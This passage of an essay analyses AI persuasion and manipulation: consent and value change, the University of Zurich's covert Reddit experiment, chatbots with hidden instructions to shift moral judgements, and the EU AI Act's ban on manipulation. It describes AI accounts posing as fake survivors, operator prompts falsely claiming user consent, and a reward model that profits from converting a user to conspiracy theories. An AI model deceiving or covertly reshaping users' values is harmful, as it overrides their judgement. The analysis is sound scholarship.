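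Even a relevant message shouldn't exploit a person's weakness, and the chatbot could learn of one from the conversation alone. Suppose a new mother mentions that she lies awake imagining her baby's death. The chatbot could use this to frighten her into booking, or it could tell her the actual risk and offer a call with a nurse. Both replies use the same disclosure, so a rule about which data the chatbot may use would either allow both or forbid both.

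A reviewer can easily check whether the agency is sending incompatible messages by asking the chatbot the same questions in Somali and English and comparing the answers. If it mentions side effects only to English speakers, the agency should have to explain why. Comparison is harder when an assistant adapts to individuals. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study in which Princeton University researchers recruited 167 ChatGPT users in states with close Senate races. Each user's browser sent the same political questions through the user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of them switched on and twice with it off. Memory changed the answers slightly more than chance variation did. In this preliminary analysis, the change leaned towards the user's own party, but too slightly to be statistically certain. As outsiders,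 the researchers needed volunteers, but a developer could run the same comparison on any operator's agent.

The way the campaign texting agent adapts its replies is clearly acceptable, because it discusses the issues that voters raise. Human canvassers also record who supports their candidate, so it would be odd to forbid the agent to keep a support score, even though the score looks more sinister. Greenwood's interview describes an application that now lets canvassers dictate notes about each household straight into the voter's record.

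Passing on the full transcript is harder to justify. A volunteer who heard about a woman's racist parents might write down "cares about discrimination" and leave out the rest. The agent passes on every word, and some people may tell a machine things they would not tell a volunteer. The campaign could address most of these concerns by telling voters at the start that staff will read and score the conversation, and by deleting private details unrelated to the election.

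How the campaign later uses the transcripts deserves more scrutiny than the conversation itself. For example, the campaign might ask an AI model to list every voter who mentioned a debt or a death in the family and draft a text to each of them. The purpose might be to explain a debt-relief policy or to reach people while they are frightened. A reviewer would have to read the drafts to tell which, and could do so only if the campaign used the same developer's model for the conversations and the drafts.

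## Consent, endorsement and the changing of values

The people behind the family-size drama and the leaning assistant want to change what their audiences care about. The criteria so far do not settle whether the drama is legitimate, and they only partly settle the question for the assistant. A natural suggestion is that a change in someone's values is legitimate if the person agreed to it beforehand or approved of it afterwards.

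### How values differ from beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland when it shelters endangered species. Or it might leave his beliefs about the forest accurate but pressure him into putting economic needs before conservation. Visiting the forest with a biologist would correct the false belief, but it couldn't show whether the new priority was a mistake, because people who agree on every fact about a forest can still disagree about how much it matters.

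The person's own verdict on the change isn't much help either, because they judge it by their new values. John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s, and in 1788 he published a pamphlet in which he wrote that his heart now shuddered at the trade. He was glad to have changed, but he was judging by the values he had acquired. If he had moved in the opposite direction, he would probably have dismissed his earlier scruples as sentimental.

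Beliefs and values often change together. Someone who learns how much pain a pig can feel may start to care about pigs, and a reviewer can at least check the claim about pain. Cases are harder to judge when a person's values change but their factual beliefs change little or not at all.

Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured beliefs or policy opinions. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgements instead. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a 9-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

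The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating of an act was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of the acts it had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. The average for the acts it had condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had rated any act low enough to be included. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations.

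The study is small, and its design pushed every rating towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it.

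The abstract's description of these as changes in "foundational moral values" is also a stretch. Sharma and colleagues reserve "values" for principles that guide a person's judgement across many situations, whereas the experiment retested participants' judgements of the same acts they had just discussed. The safest conclusion is that a short conversation can shift particular moral judgements for at least two weeks.

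### Abolition and smoking

Almost everyone now sees some changes in a society's values as legitimate, such as Britain's turn against slavery. The organised campaign against the slave trade began there in 1787, and its leaders worked under their own names. They circulated a diagram showing how tightly captives were packed aboard a ship called the *Brookes*, and Olaudah Equiano, who had himself been enslaved, toured the country selling his autobiography. Planters and merchants, who had money and allies in Parliament, answered at length. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

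Attitudes to smoking changed more recently. In 1964, the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and over the following decades many Americans came to see smoking near other people as wrong as well as unhealthy. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this kind of shift, from a matter of taste to a matter of morals, "moralization". Taxes and bans also helped change attitudes, so persuasion was only part of the cause.

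People welcome these changes because the new values are better, but that doesn't show that the method was acceptable. Suppose someone had ended British support for slavery in 1787 by putting a drug in the water that made people hate it. Given what enslaved people were suffering, the drug might well have been justified. It would still have wronged the people who drank it, whereas Equiano's book didn't wrong its readers.

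Several features of the real campaigns help explain the difference. Audiences knew who was trying to change their minds, and for decades they also heard the other side from well-funded opponents. The campaigners' main factual claims held up. They also appealed to values that people already had, such as a dislike of cruelty, and argued that people's conduct didn't fit those values. A Briton who gave up slave-grown sugar could have explained why, and learning more about the campaign would have given him little reason to reverse his decision.

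Nobody had asked the British or American public for permission. If these changes were legitimate, then not every change in a society's values requires advance consent.

### Agreeing in advance

Consent still matters a great deal in individual cases. A smoker might install an app to send her pictures that make smoking repulsive when she most wants a cigarette. A betting company that texts a gambler on payday uses the same kind of knowledge about him, but the smoker chose the goal, knows the method and can delete the app.

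She has agreed to feel disgust at cigarettes, but not at her husband, who still smokes. Her agreement also wouldn't cover the app's owner taking money from a maker of nicotine gum to build up her loyalty to the brand.

People also change their minds about what they agreed to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. Either instruction could reflect what Alice really wants. It would help if the assistant had asked her at the start how she could cancel the arrangement, but most people don't set such terms for themselves.

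A ministry can't get each of ten million viewers to consent to a campaign, and a majority can't consent for the rest. Defenders of public campaigns sometimes reply that citizens tacitly accept persuasion by taking part in public life. This is plausible for speeches and posters, but tacit consent covers only methods people expect, so it can't justify those that work by being unexpected.

Agreeing to be entertained or informed doesn't mean agreeing to be changed. Someone who opens a serious novel may hope it will change her, but she hasn't agreed to a particular change that a third party has paid for. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe has agreed to even less.

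Another problem is that manipulation can produce consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid, but agree far less about which influences are manipulative. A reviewer therefore needs an account of manipulation that doesn't rely on consent to tell whether a person's consent is valid.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

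A 2025 dispute concerned what users of a Reddit forum had agreed to. On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly joined these discussions with accounts run by AI.

The abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment that ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. For each reply, the system drafted 16 candidates, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The system then waited between 10 minutes and three hours, usually about 15 minutes, before posting.

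| Author of the reply | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post | 16.8% |
| AI, personalised | The post, and the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed from up to 100 past posts and comments | 18.0% |
| AI, community style | The post, and training on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human users | Not applicable | 2.7% |

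These figures probably overstate the AI's advantage. The human baseline includes careless replies, although the generic and personalised versions also outperformed at least 96% of the forum's most successful debaters. The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers counted only 478 because the rest later disappeared. If people who gave deltas were less likely to delete their posts, excluding the missing posts would inflate the rates. A delta can also mark a small concession. The guessed personal details made no clear difference.

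The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after running it. The moderators then told users in an announcement that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. The researchers had defended their work as "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but said the experiment would have been impossible otherwise and that the subject was important enough to justify it.

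The users had asked for their views to be challenged, which makes this a better test of consent than most cases, but they had asked people, under rules that excluded undisclosed bots. The AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Readers had agreed to weigh arguments and testimony, but the testimony was fake, and anyone who changed their mind after hearing from the survivor was relying partly on the belief that he had lived through it.

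The moderators filed an ethics complaint, saying that the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes a statement saying that the researchers had decided not to publish their results.

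iAfrica, a news site, adds a detail that matters for anyone who reviews AI use. The instructions to the models falsely said that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". An operator can write such a sentence in seconds, and the model usually has no way to check it. A reviewer should therefore treat a claim of consent in an operator's instructions as a claim to verify.

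### Approval afterwards

If consent beforehand is rare, perhaps approval afterwards can replace it. Philosophers of autonomy have worked on the similar question of what makes a desire a person's own.

John Christman argued in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. On his account, it is her own if she noticed the process that produced it and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if she had noticed. Her lack of resistance doesn't count if something such as hypnosis had weakened her ability to reflect, or if she was deceiving herself. In later work, he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history.

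Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a case that shows why history seems to matter. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to the subject over many years. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who, without her knowledge, erase her competing values and install copies of Ann's.

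When Beth now reflects on her priorities, she fully approves of them, as Ann does of hers. Although the two women now think alike, Mele holds that only Ann's devotion is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

Beth's case also raises a problem for Christman's condition, because whether she would have resisted the change depends on whether we consult the old Beth or the new one. The old Beth would have fought the brainwashers, but the new Beth may be grateful to them.

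This leads to the central objection to judging a value change by the person's approval:

1. People judge a change in their values by the values they hold at the time of judging.
2. A successful manipulation of someone's values leaves them with the values the manipulator wanted.
3. By those values, the change usually looks like an improvement.
4. So people whose values someone has successfully manipulated will usually approve of the change.
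5. People who changed their values for good reasons will usually approve too.
6. Therefore approval can't show that a change was legitimate.

For example, suppose 1,000 people come to believe that eating meat is wrong after a year of open debate with farmers and vegetarians. Another 1,000 come to believe it after playing a phone game that conditioned them without their knowledge by flashing images of rotting carcasses beside ordinary meals. When asked, 95% of each group say they are glad they changed their minds. If a reviewer picks one of these 1,900 satisfied people at random, the chance that she was in the debate group is 950 in 1,900, or 50%, the same as it was before anyone asked her.

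Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with a formal model in which an AI's actions can change the preferences of the person it serves. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him want to see more of them. He dislikes the theories at first, so the system loses 100 points for showing them. Once his preferences have changed, it gains 100 points each time it shows him another. By the third step it has gained more than it lost, so a system designed to maximise the total of Bob's moment-by-moment satisfaction will convert him. A system that scores every step by Bob's final preferences has even more freedom to influence him, which they call "carte blanche".

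They add that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable, such as one where Bob dreads physiotherapy and comes to love it. The pattern of approval would be the same as with the conspiracy theories, so something other than the pattern must explain why only the conspiracy case seems objectionable.

The objection's weakest premise is its third. Most manipulation changes only a few of a person's values. A man tricked by a film into admiring a general may still value honesty, and may be furious when he learns about the trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation from "global" manipulation, which reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. The objection is close to decisive in cases of global manipulation, such as Beth's. In ordinary cases, it shows only that a person's approval is poor evidence until they have had a chance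 to judge the change by their other values.

A study by Sharma and colleagues illustrates how little we can infer from people's silence. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and other institutions used AI models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users who had made moral judgements untrue to their own values, and found none. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and they warn that people can lose touch with their values without noticing.

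In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of positive ratings than average. A thumbs-up is much weaker approval than considered endorsement, but a company that treated high ratings as proof that its assistant respected people's values would still make the mistake the objection describes.

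### Four repairs

*Approval by the earlier self.* The most direct repair is to let the person judge the change by the values she held before it. This gives the right answer for the smoker and for Beth. But it can also trap people. It would have let every defender of slavery in 1787 block his own change of heart. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves the preferences a user had at the start, including his attachment to unhealthy habits of thought, and so encourages those habits.

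They also examine a stricter rule, which permits an influence only if no version of the person, before or after it, would judge the outcome worse than if the AI had done nothing. This rule protects people well, but often the only policy that satisfies it is doing nothing. They compare eight such standards, and every one either allows undesirable influence or forbids too much.

A better version requires the earlier self to approve the method of change rather than the result. A merchant in 1787 might have hated the thought of becoming an abolitionist and still agreed that he would have no complaint if he changed his mind after hearing both sides. He would hardly have accepted the same change if a drug in the water had caused it.

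In the endorsement test, people learn how their values changed before they say whether they approve. The table continues the example of the meat-eaters, again with invented figures.

| Question put to 1,000 people in each group | Approve: debate | Approve: conditioning | Chance that someone who approves came from the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you changed? | 950 | 950 | 50% |
| Are you still glad, now that you know how it happened? | 900 | 300 | 75% |
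| The same question, if the game also taught players not to care how they got their values | 900 | 900 | 50% |

In the middle row, the answers become useful evidence, especially the refusals, since 700 of the 800 people who don't approve came from the game. The last row shows how a thorough manipulator could defeat the test, but this takes more work than changing a single value, so the test is probably worth running on ordinary campaigns.

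The test has a practical weakness because people tend to keep what they already have. In the Princeton experiment, for example, learning that a chatbot had steered them made only a few more shoppers give up their book. People can also resent a method and keep the value. A woman who learns that a soya company secretly paid for the film that made her a vegetarian may feel cheated and still think she was wrong to eat meat. The test should therefore ask about the method and the value separately.

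A value that survives years of contact with capable opponents has passed a test that the manipulator doesn't control. The British public's opposition to slavery, for example, lasted even though planters kept making their case long after the public had turned against them. The main advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. It fails when the influence also teaches people to distrust everyone who disagrees, as many cults do. People also have to actually encounter the rival views, so a rival channel that nobody watches does little good.

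Mele gives weight to whether a person could shed the value if she tried. Someone conditioned to feel physically sick at the thought of meat has little choice about avoiding it. But many people couldn't stop loving their children, and few people would call that love illegitimate. Difficulty in shedding a value is therefore a warning sign only when someone else deliberately created that difficulty.

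### Dramas that changed family choices

Television gives the best evidence on whether fiction can affect decisions as personal as having children. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied Brazil, where the network Globo produced most of the popular serial dramas known as *novelas*. From 1970 to 1991, the families in these dramas were much smaller than real ones. Globo's signal reached different areas at different times, so La Ferrara and colleagues could use census data from those years to compare births in places with and without it.

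Women in areas with Globo's signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. The names parents chose and the content of the dramas both suggest that the dramas contributed to the effect, not just the arrival of television.

This is good evidence that fiction changed behaviour, but weaker evidence that it changed values. Some women may have come to want fewer children, while others may already have wanted small families and learned from the dramas that respectable people had them.

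The American series *16 and Pregnant*, which followed pregnant teenagers, is closer to deliberate persuasion. Its makers at MTV called it "a cautionary tale", according to Medical Xpress (2014). Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it accounted for 24% of the fall in US teenage births over the period they studied. They also found signs on Google and Twitter that it increased interest in contraception and abortion.

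Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018) re-examined the result in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. The original study had compared areas where MTV was more popular before the series began with areas where it was less popular. The effect disappeared when they allowed trends in birth rates to vary with an area's ethnic make-up or unemployment. They also found an apparent effect long before the first broadcast, which suggests that the areas were already diverging for other reasons. Kearney and Levine have since defended their conclusion, but the Brazilian study now looks like the stronger evidence.

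Even if the series reduced births, it may not have changed what viewers cared about. Few 16-year-olds want a baby, and a programme that shows them how hard it is to raise one mainly helps them act on a preference they already have. Most of them would probably approve if they learned what its makers were trying to do.

### The family-size drama and the leaning assistant

Viewers of the family-size drama have agreed to watch a story. An opening title saying that the state had paid for the series to encourage larger families would let them decide whether to watch it knowing that. This wouldn't mean the whole audience had consented, but it would put the drama in roughly the same position as an anti-smoking film.

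To check whether it had respected the viewers of its drama, a ministry could run the endorsement test on a sample of them. It would explain how the writers had used AI and what they were trying to achieve, then ask those who now wanted more children how they felt about the method and about the wish itself. If most were untroubled by both, and also watched dramas that showed happy small families, it would be hard to call the change illicit. If most felt cheated, the ministry could hardly justify making a second series.

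The more lasting the actions that a new value leads to, the less a sponsor can rely on people's later approval. A viewer persuaded to want a third child can lose that desire within a year, but having the child is irreversible. A drama that persuaded people to have fewer children could also have permanent effects, for those who changed their minds too late.

The leaning assistant does much worse. Its users often ask for moral guidance, and in the Claude conversations where Sharma and colleagues saw a risk to people's value judgements, nearly all the users had sought the AI's verdict. But users who ask for a verdict haven't thereby agreed to receive one that the operator has fixed in advance for everybody.

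The endorsement test is also much weaker against this assistant. The film about the general left its viewer's honesty intact, so he could use it to judge the trick. But a slight lean in every answer, on work, family, money and politics, could eventually affect most of the values a person would use to judge the lean. That would slowly approach global manipulation, where a person's approval is weakest as evidence. Users would also meet many rival views through the assistant itself, and they couldn't easily undo a change they had never noticed. Even a warning may not protect them, since Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when people were warned.

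The operator could measure the effect by giving some users the assistant with the lean and others the ordinary assistant, then comparing their values after a year. This would come close to a baseline that Carroll and colleagues use, which is how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI's influence. Using volunteers who knew about the experiment would be fair to them, but might miss how the lean affects people who are unaware of it. Running the experiment without telling participants would repeat the Zurich researchers' mistake on a far larger scale.

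## Whether harm must be shown: the EU AI Act and human rights law

Suppose the operator ran this experiment with willing volunteers and found that a year of slanted answers had changed what they cared about, but that none of them was poorer, sicker or unhappier than the people who had used the ordinary assistant. Someone who judged influence by harm, the last of the six criteria, might see nothing to object to.

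The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Human rights bodies have been more willing to treat interference with a person's thinking as a wrong in itself.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's judgement, and on their definition manipulation always involves this harm, even when the manipulation fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what a person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

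For example, a financial adviser might try to frighten a retired man into moving his savings to a fund that pays her commission. If he ignores her, she has done him process harm but no outcome harm. The same is true if he moves the money and the fund happens to double. If the fund collapses, she has done him both kinds of harm. An honest adviser whose sound recommendation loses money has caused a bad outcome without subverting anyone's judgement.

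A ban that requires both kinds of harm excludes trivial cases. A man who invents a dinner reservation to get his wife to her surprise party has subverted her judgement, but nobody would want a regulator to intervene. Letting regulators punish any subversion of judgement would also give them a great deal of discretion, because even careful reviewers disagree about which messages are manipulative, whereas they would find it easier to agree on whether someone has lost their savings.

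But harm can take years to appear, and a regulator who waits for it may act too late. It can also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Akbulut and colleagues point out that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. They add that developers testing a model before release can observe how it behaves, but not what eventually happens to its users, so a test based only on outcomes is of limited use to them.

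Harm is also hard to judge when manipulation changes a person's values. A chatbot might manipulate a woman into caring less about her career and more about her parish, so that she earns less but is content. Whether she is worse off depends on whether a regulator uses her old values or her new ones, which is the same difficulty the endorsement test has.

A ban should require a bad outcome if it exists to protect people's welfare, but if it exists to protect their authority over their own minds, the manipulation itself is harm enough. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, compares gambling with voting. Someone a company manipulates into gambling may lose money, whereas a manipulated voter loses authorship of her vote, presumably even if the candidate serves her interests well.

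### Article 5(1)(a), condition by condition

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU's executive explained how it reads the article in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
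2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

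The Act doesn't define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, so the Commission defines them. Subliminal techniques influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Examples include images flashed too quickly to register and "misdirection", which draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. They count even if the person knows about them but can't resist, so the ban is wider than the account of manipulation as hidden influence. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

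An AI system can meet this condition even if nobody planned it. It might learn manipulative behavior from its training data, or because human raters rewarded that behavior. A chatbot that only gets facts wrong usually does not meet the condition, provided its maker has warned users and built in safeguards.

The EU AI Act's ban covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so an authority does not have to prove what a persuader intended. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose maker wants to help people live healthily, but which pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The ban would still apply if the maker took no suitable steps to prevent this.

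*Material distortion* requires substantial influence. Borrowing from consumer law, the Commission says that an authority need only show that a technique is likely to distort the decisions of an average member of the audience. The authority can consider a particular individual instead when the system tailors its messages so closely that the average is of little use. The Commission also cites a court ruling that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, so the ban could cover paltering.

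*Significant harm.* The Commission names physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether a harm is significant, an authority considers its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates and whether it can be reversed. Bruises normally don't count as significant, but emotional dependence on a companion app does when it leads to suicidal behaviour.

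The original 2021 proposal was much narrower. According to Cohen, it covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups, and only where physical or psychological harm was likely. She objected that the real danger of AI lies less in hidden images than in its growing ability to find and exploit individuals' weaknesses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces how legislators widened the text to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects, harm to groups and financial loss. They kept the harm requirement, and the Forum still considers the threshold high.

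### What counts as lawful persuasion

In paragraphs 127 to 133 of the guidelines, the Commission describes the "lawful persuasion" that the ban does not cover. The persuader is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. Lawful persuasion also aligns the interests of both sides, people can freely choose whether to undergo it, and it complies with other laws, such as those on data protection. The Commission allows emotional appeals and says that advertising is not manipulative "in itself", even when AI personalises it.

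These are sensible things to look for, but the Commission doesn't say which are essential, and it qualifies most of them with phrases such as "in most cases" or "often". Two of them are also poor guides. A tenants' group that openly persuades a landlord to vote for rent control has not served his interests, but it has done nothing wrong. And compliance with other laws can't settle whether a practice is manipulative unless those laws already prohibit manipulation. The Commission claims only that compliant practices are more likely to be lawful, which helps a company's lawyers but doesn't resolve the hard cases.

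Three of the Commission's examples involve subliminal techniques, and together they show how much depends on the harm requirement. The Commission says an app that uses these techniques to teach a foreign language isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and its users freely consent. It also says psychological treatment may use them if the patient explicitly consents and the therapist follows medical standards.

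The third, in paragraph 134, is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission puts it outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Quitting is unpleasant, but the discomfort passes and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits.

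This example leaves open whether the users agreed to the subliminal part. If they did, the chatbot resembles the app that a smoker installs to make cigarettes repulsive to her. If they didn't, it works on them in ways they can neither notice nor resist, and Article 5 still permits it because the result is good. The Commission therefore tolerates process harm when no serious outcome harm is likely, at least under this article. Other laws may still forbid what the chatbot does.

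The same reasoning applies to less popular aims. A state could put subliminal messages favouring large families into a television drama. Raising an extra child is expensive, but few viewers would suffer a financial loss, an injury or a mental illness that an authority could confidently trace to the messages.

### Whether a change of values can be a significant harm

The argument that Article 5(1)(a) has a gap runs as follows:

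1. The ban applies only if distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
2. The main harms the Commission recognises are physical, psychological, financial and economic.
3. A manipulator could slowly change a population's values without doing any of these to an identifiable person.
4. So the ban may not cover such manipulation.

Suppose an AI system gradually made a country's citizens more deferential to officials. They might complain less and vote differently, but none of them could point to an injury. The third condition is also an obstacle because it concerns behaviour and decisions, and people can hold a new value for years before it affects any decision that a regulator could examine.

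Parts of the guidelines could also support a broader reading. The Commission defines subliminal techniques partly by their effect on "value- and opinion-formation", and says that a person's ability to decide can be impaired when they form opinions and beliefs. It adds that the harms it lists may combine with broader societal harms, and that authorities should consider systemic and indirect effects. In discussing the companion ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, it mentions the shaping of children's values and treats social polarisation as a possible harm. A lawyer could argue from this that a covertly engineered shift in how a country votes significantly harms a group, even if no member has suffered a separate loss.

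This reading is arguable, but the text gives it limited support. The Commission says that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case". It presents societal harm as compounding individual harm, and nearly all its examples involve violence, illness or poverty. For instance, it mentions polarisation together with the risk of violence it may create. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the criterion of value- and opinion-formation "highly subjective" and expects it to be difficult to apply. It also suggests that political profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm.

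The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. Until it does, a company that slowly and covertly changed people's values would have a credible defence under Article 5.

### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The court has had little opportunity to interpret Article 5(1)(a), because authorities could not enforce the Act's prohibitions until 2 August 2026. By early December, no authority appeared to have announced a fine under the provision, and no court appeared to have ruled on it.

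The European Commission reviewed the list of banned practices in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states it consulted saw no need for changes, largely because they had no experience of enforcement to learn from. Of 547 responses to a public consultation, slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. One proposed ban, on AI-generated personas in political messaging, would have covered some of what the ministry's false citizens do. The Commission concluded that such personas did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition. It recommends a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and other EU laws leave a gap.

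Legislators nevertheless added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). The wording, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), does not require significant harm, so an authority doesn't have to show that a woman became ill or lost her job because someone made a fake nude of her.

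This shows that EU law can do without proof of harm when a practice is narrow, easy to recognise and almost universally condemned. Manipulation in general does not meet these conditions, but particular kinds may. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports a plan to ban ten manipulative design practices by name. Pretending to be a crowd of independent citizens could also go on such a list.

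The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The draft supplements the 2025 guidelines, whose account of lawful persuasion appears unchanged.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act also deals with manipulation outside Article 5. Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, and the Commission counts harmful manipulation among these, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from these companies, test their models, order corrections and impose fines.

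A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as the means. It expresses particular concern about long conversations and about influence that people can't reasonably detect.

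Akbulut and colleagues say that the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This is clearly true of Article 5 but less true of the code, which covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour and doesn't require injury to any individual. The code therefore comes closer to covering a slow change in a population's values. But because it lists persuasion among the means of manipulation, whether a particular case of persuasion is harmful manipulation depends on what counts as "distortion", which a developer has to decide for itself.

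Developers who follow the code assess what their models could do and reduce the risk, so they can act before anyone has suffered harm. Unlike a ban, the code doesn't make a particular operator's campaign illegal.

### Freedom of thought

Human rights law focuses on how people are influenced. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, protects freedom of thought. States may restrict how people act on a religion or belief, for instance to protect public health, but the treaty allows no restriction on thought itself. If a state's stop-smoking chatbot violated its users' freedom of thought, the state could not justify the violation by showing that the chatbot had saved lives.

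Such a strong right needs a careful boundary, or every advertisement would violate it. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, discussed where that boundary might lie in a 2021 report to the General Assembly (A/76/380). He treated freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts as part of the right. To identify impermissible manipulation, he considered whether the person consented, whether the influencer concealed what it was doing, whether the two had very unequal power, and whether there was harm. Harm is one of four factors in his analysis, whereas Article 5's ban on manipulation does not apply without it.

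The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gave harm an even smaller role. In a 2019 declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms, its Committee of Ministers warned that personalised and subconscious persuasion might affect people's ability to form opinions and decide independently. The ministers called for a public debate about where permissible persuasion ends. They suggested that unacceptable manipulation might be subliminal, exploit vulnerabilities or biases, or encroach on the independence and authenticity of people's decisions.

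Neither text is binding, which partly explains why both can be so broad. A company that breaches Article 5 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so legislators had good reason to require more than an encroachment on authenticity. The case for requiring harm is much weaker when the consequence is milder. A developer doesn't need proof of harm to question a customer about a hidden instruction or decline to run it.

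### The sponsored shopping assistant and the leaning assistant

If the shopping assistant presents paid recommendations as its best advice without labelling them, it probably meets the first three conditions of Article 5(1)(a). It misleads customers, and the Princeton experiment suggests that a persuasive chatbot can substantially change what people choose. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because if ten million customers each overpay by €3, they lose €30 million in total but nobody suffers a material loss. It could be met if the assistant sold loans or medical treatments.

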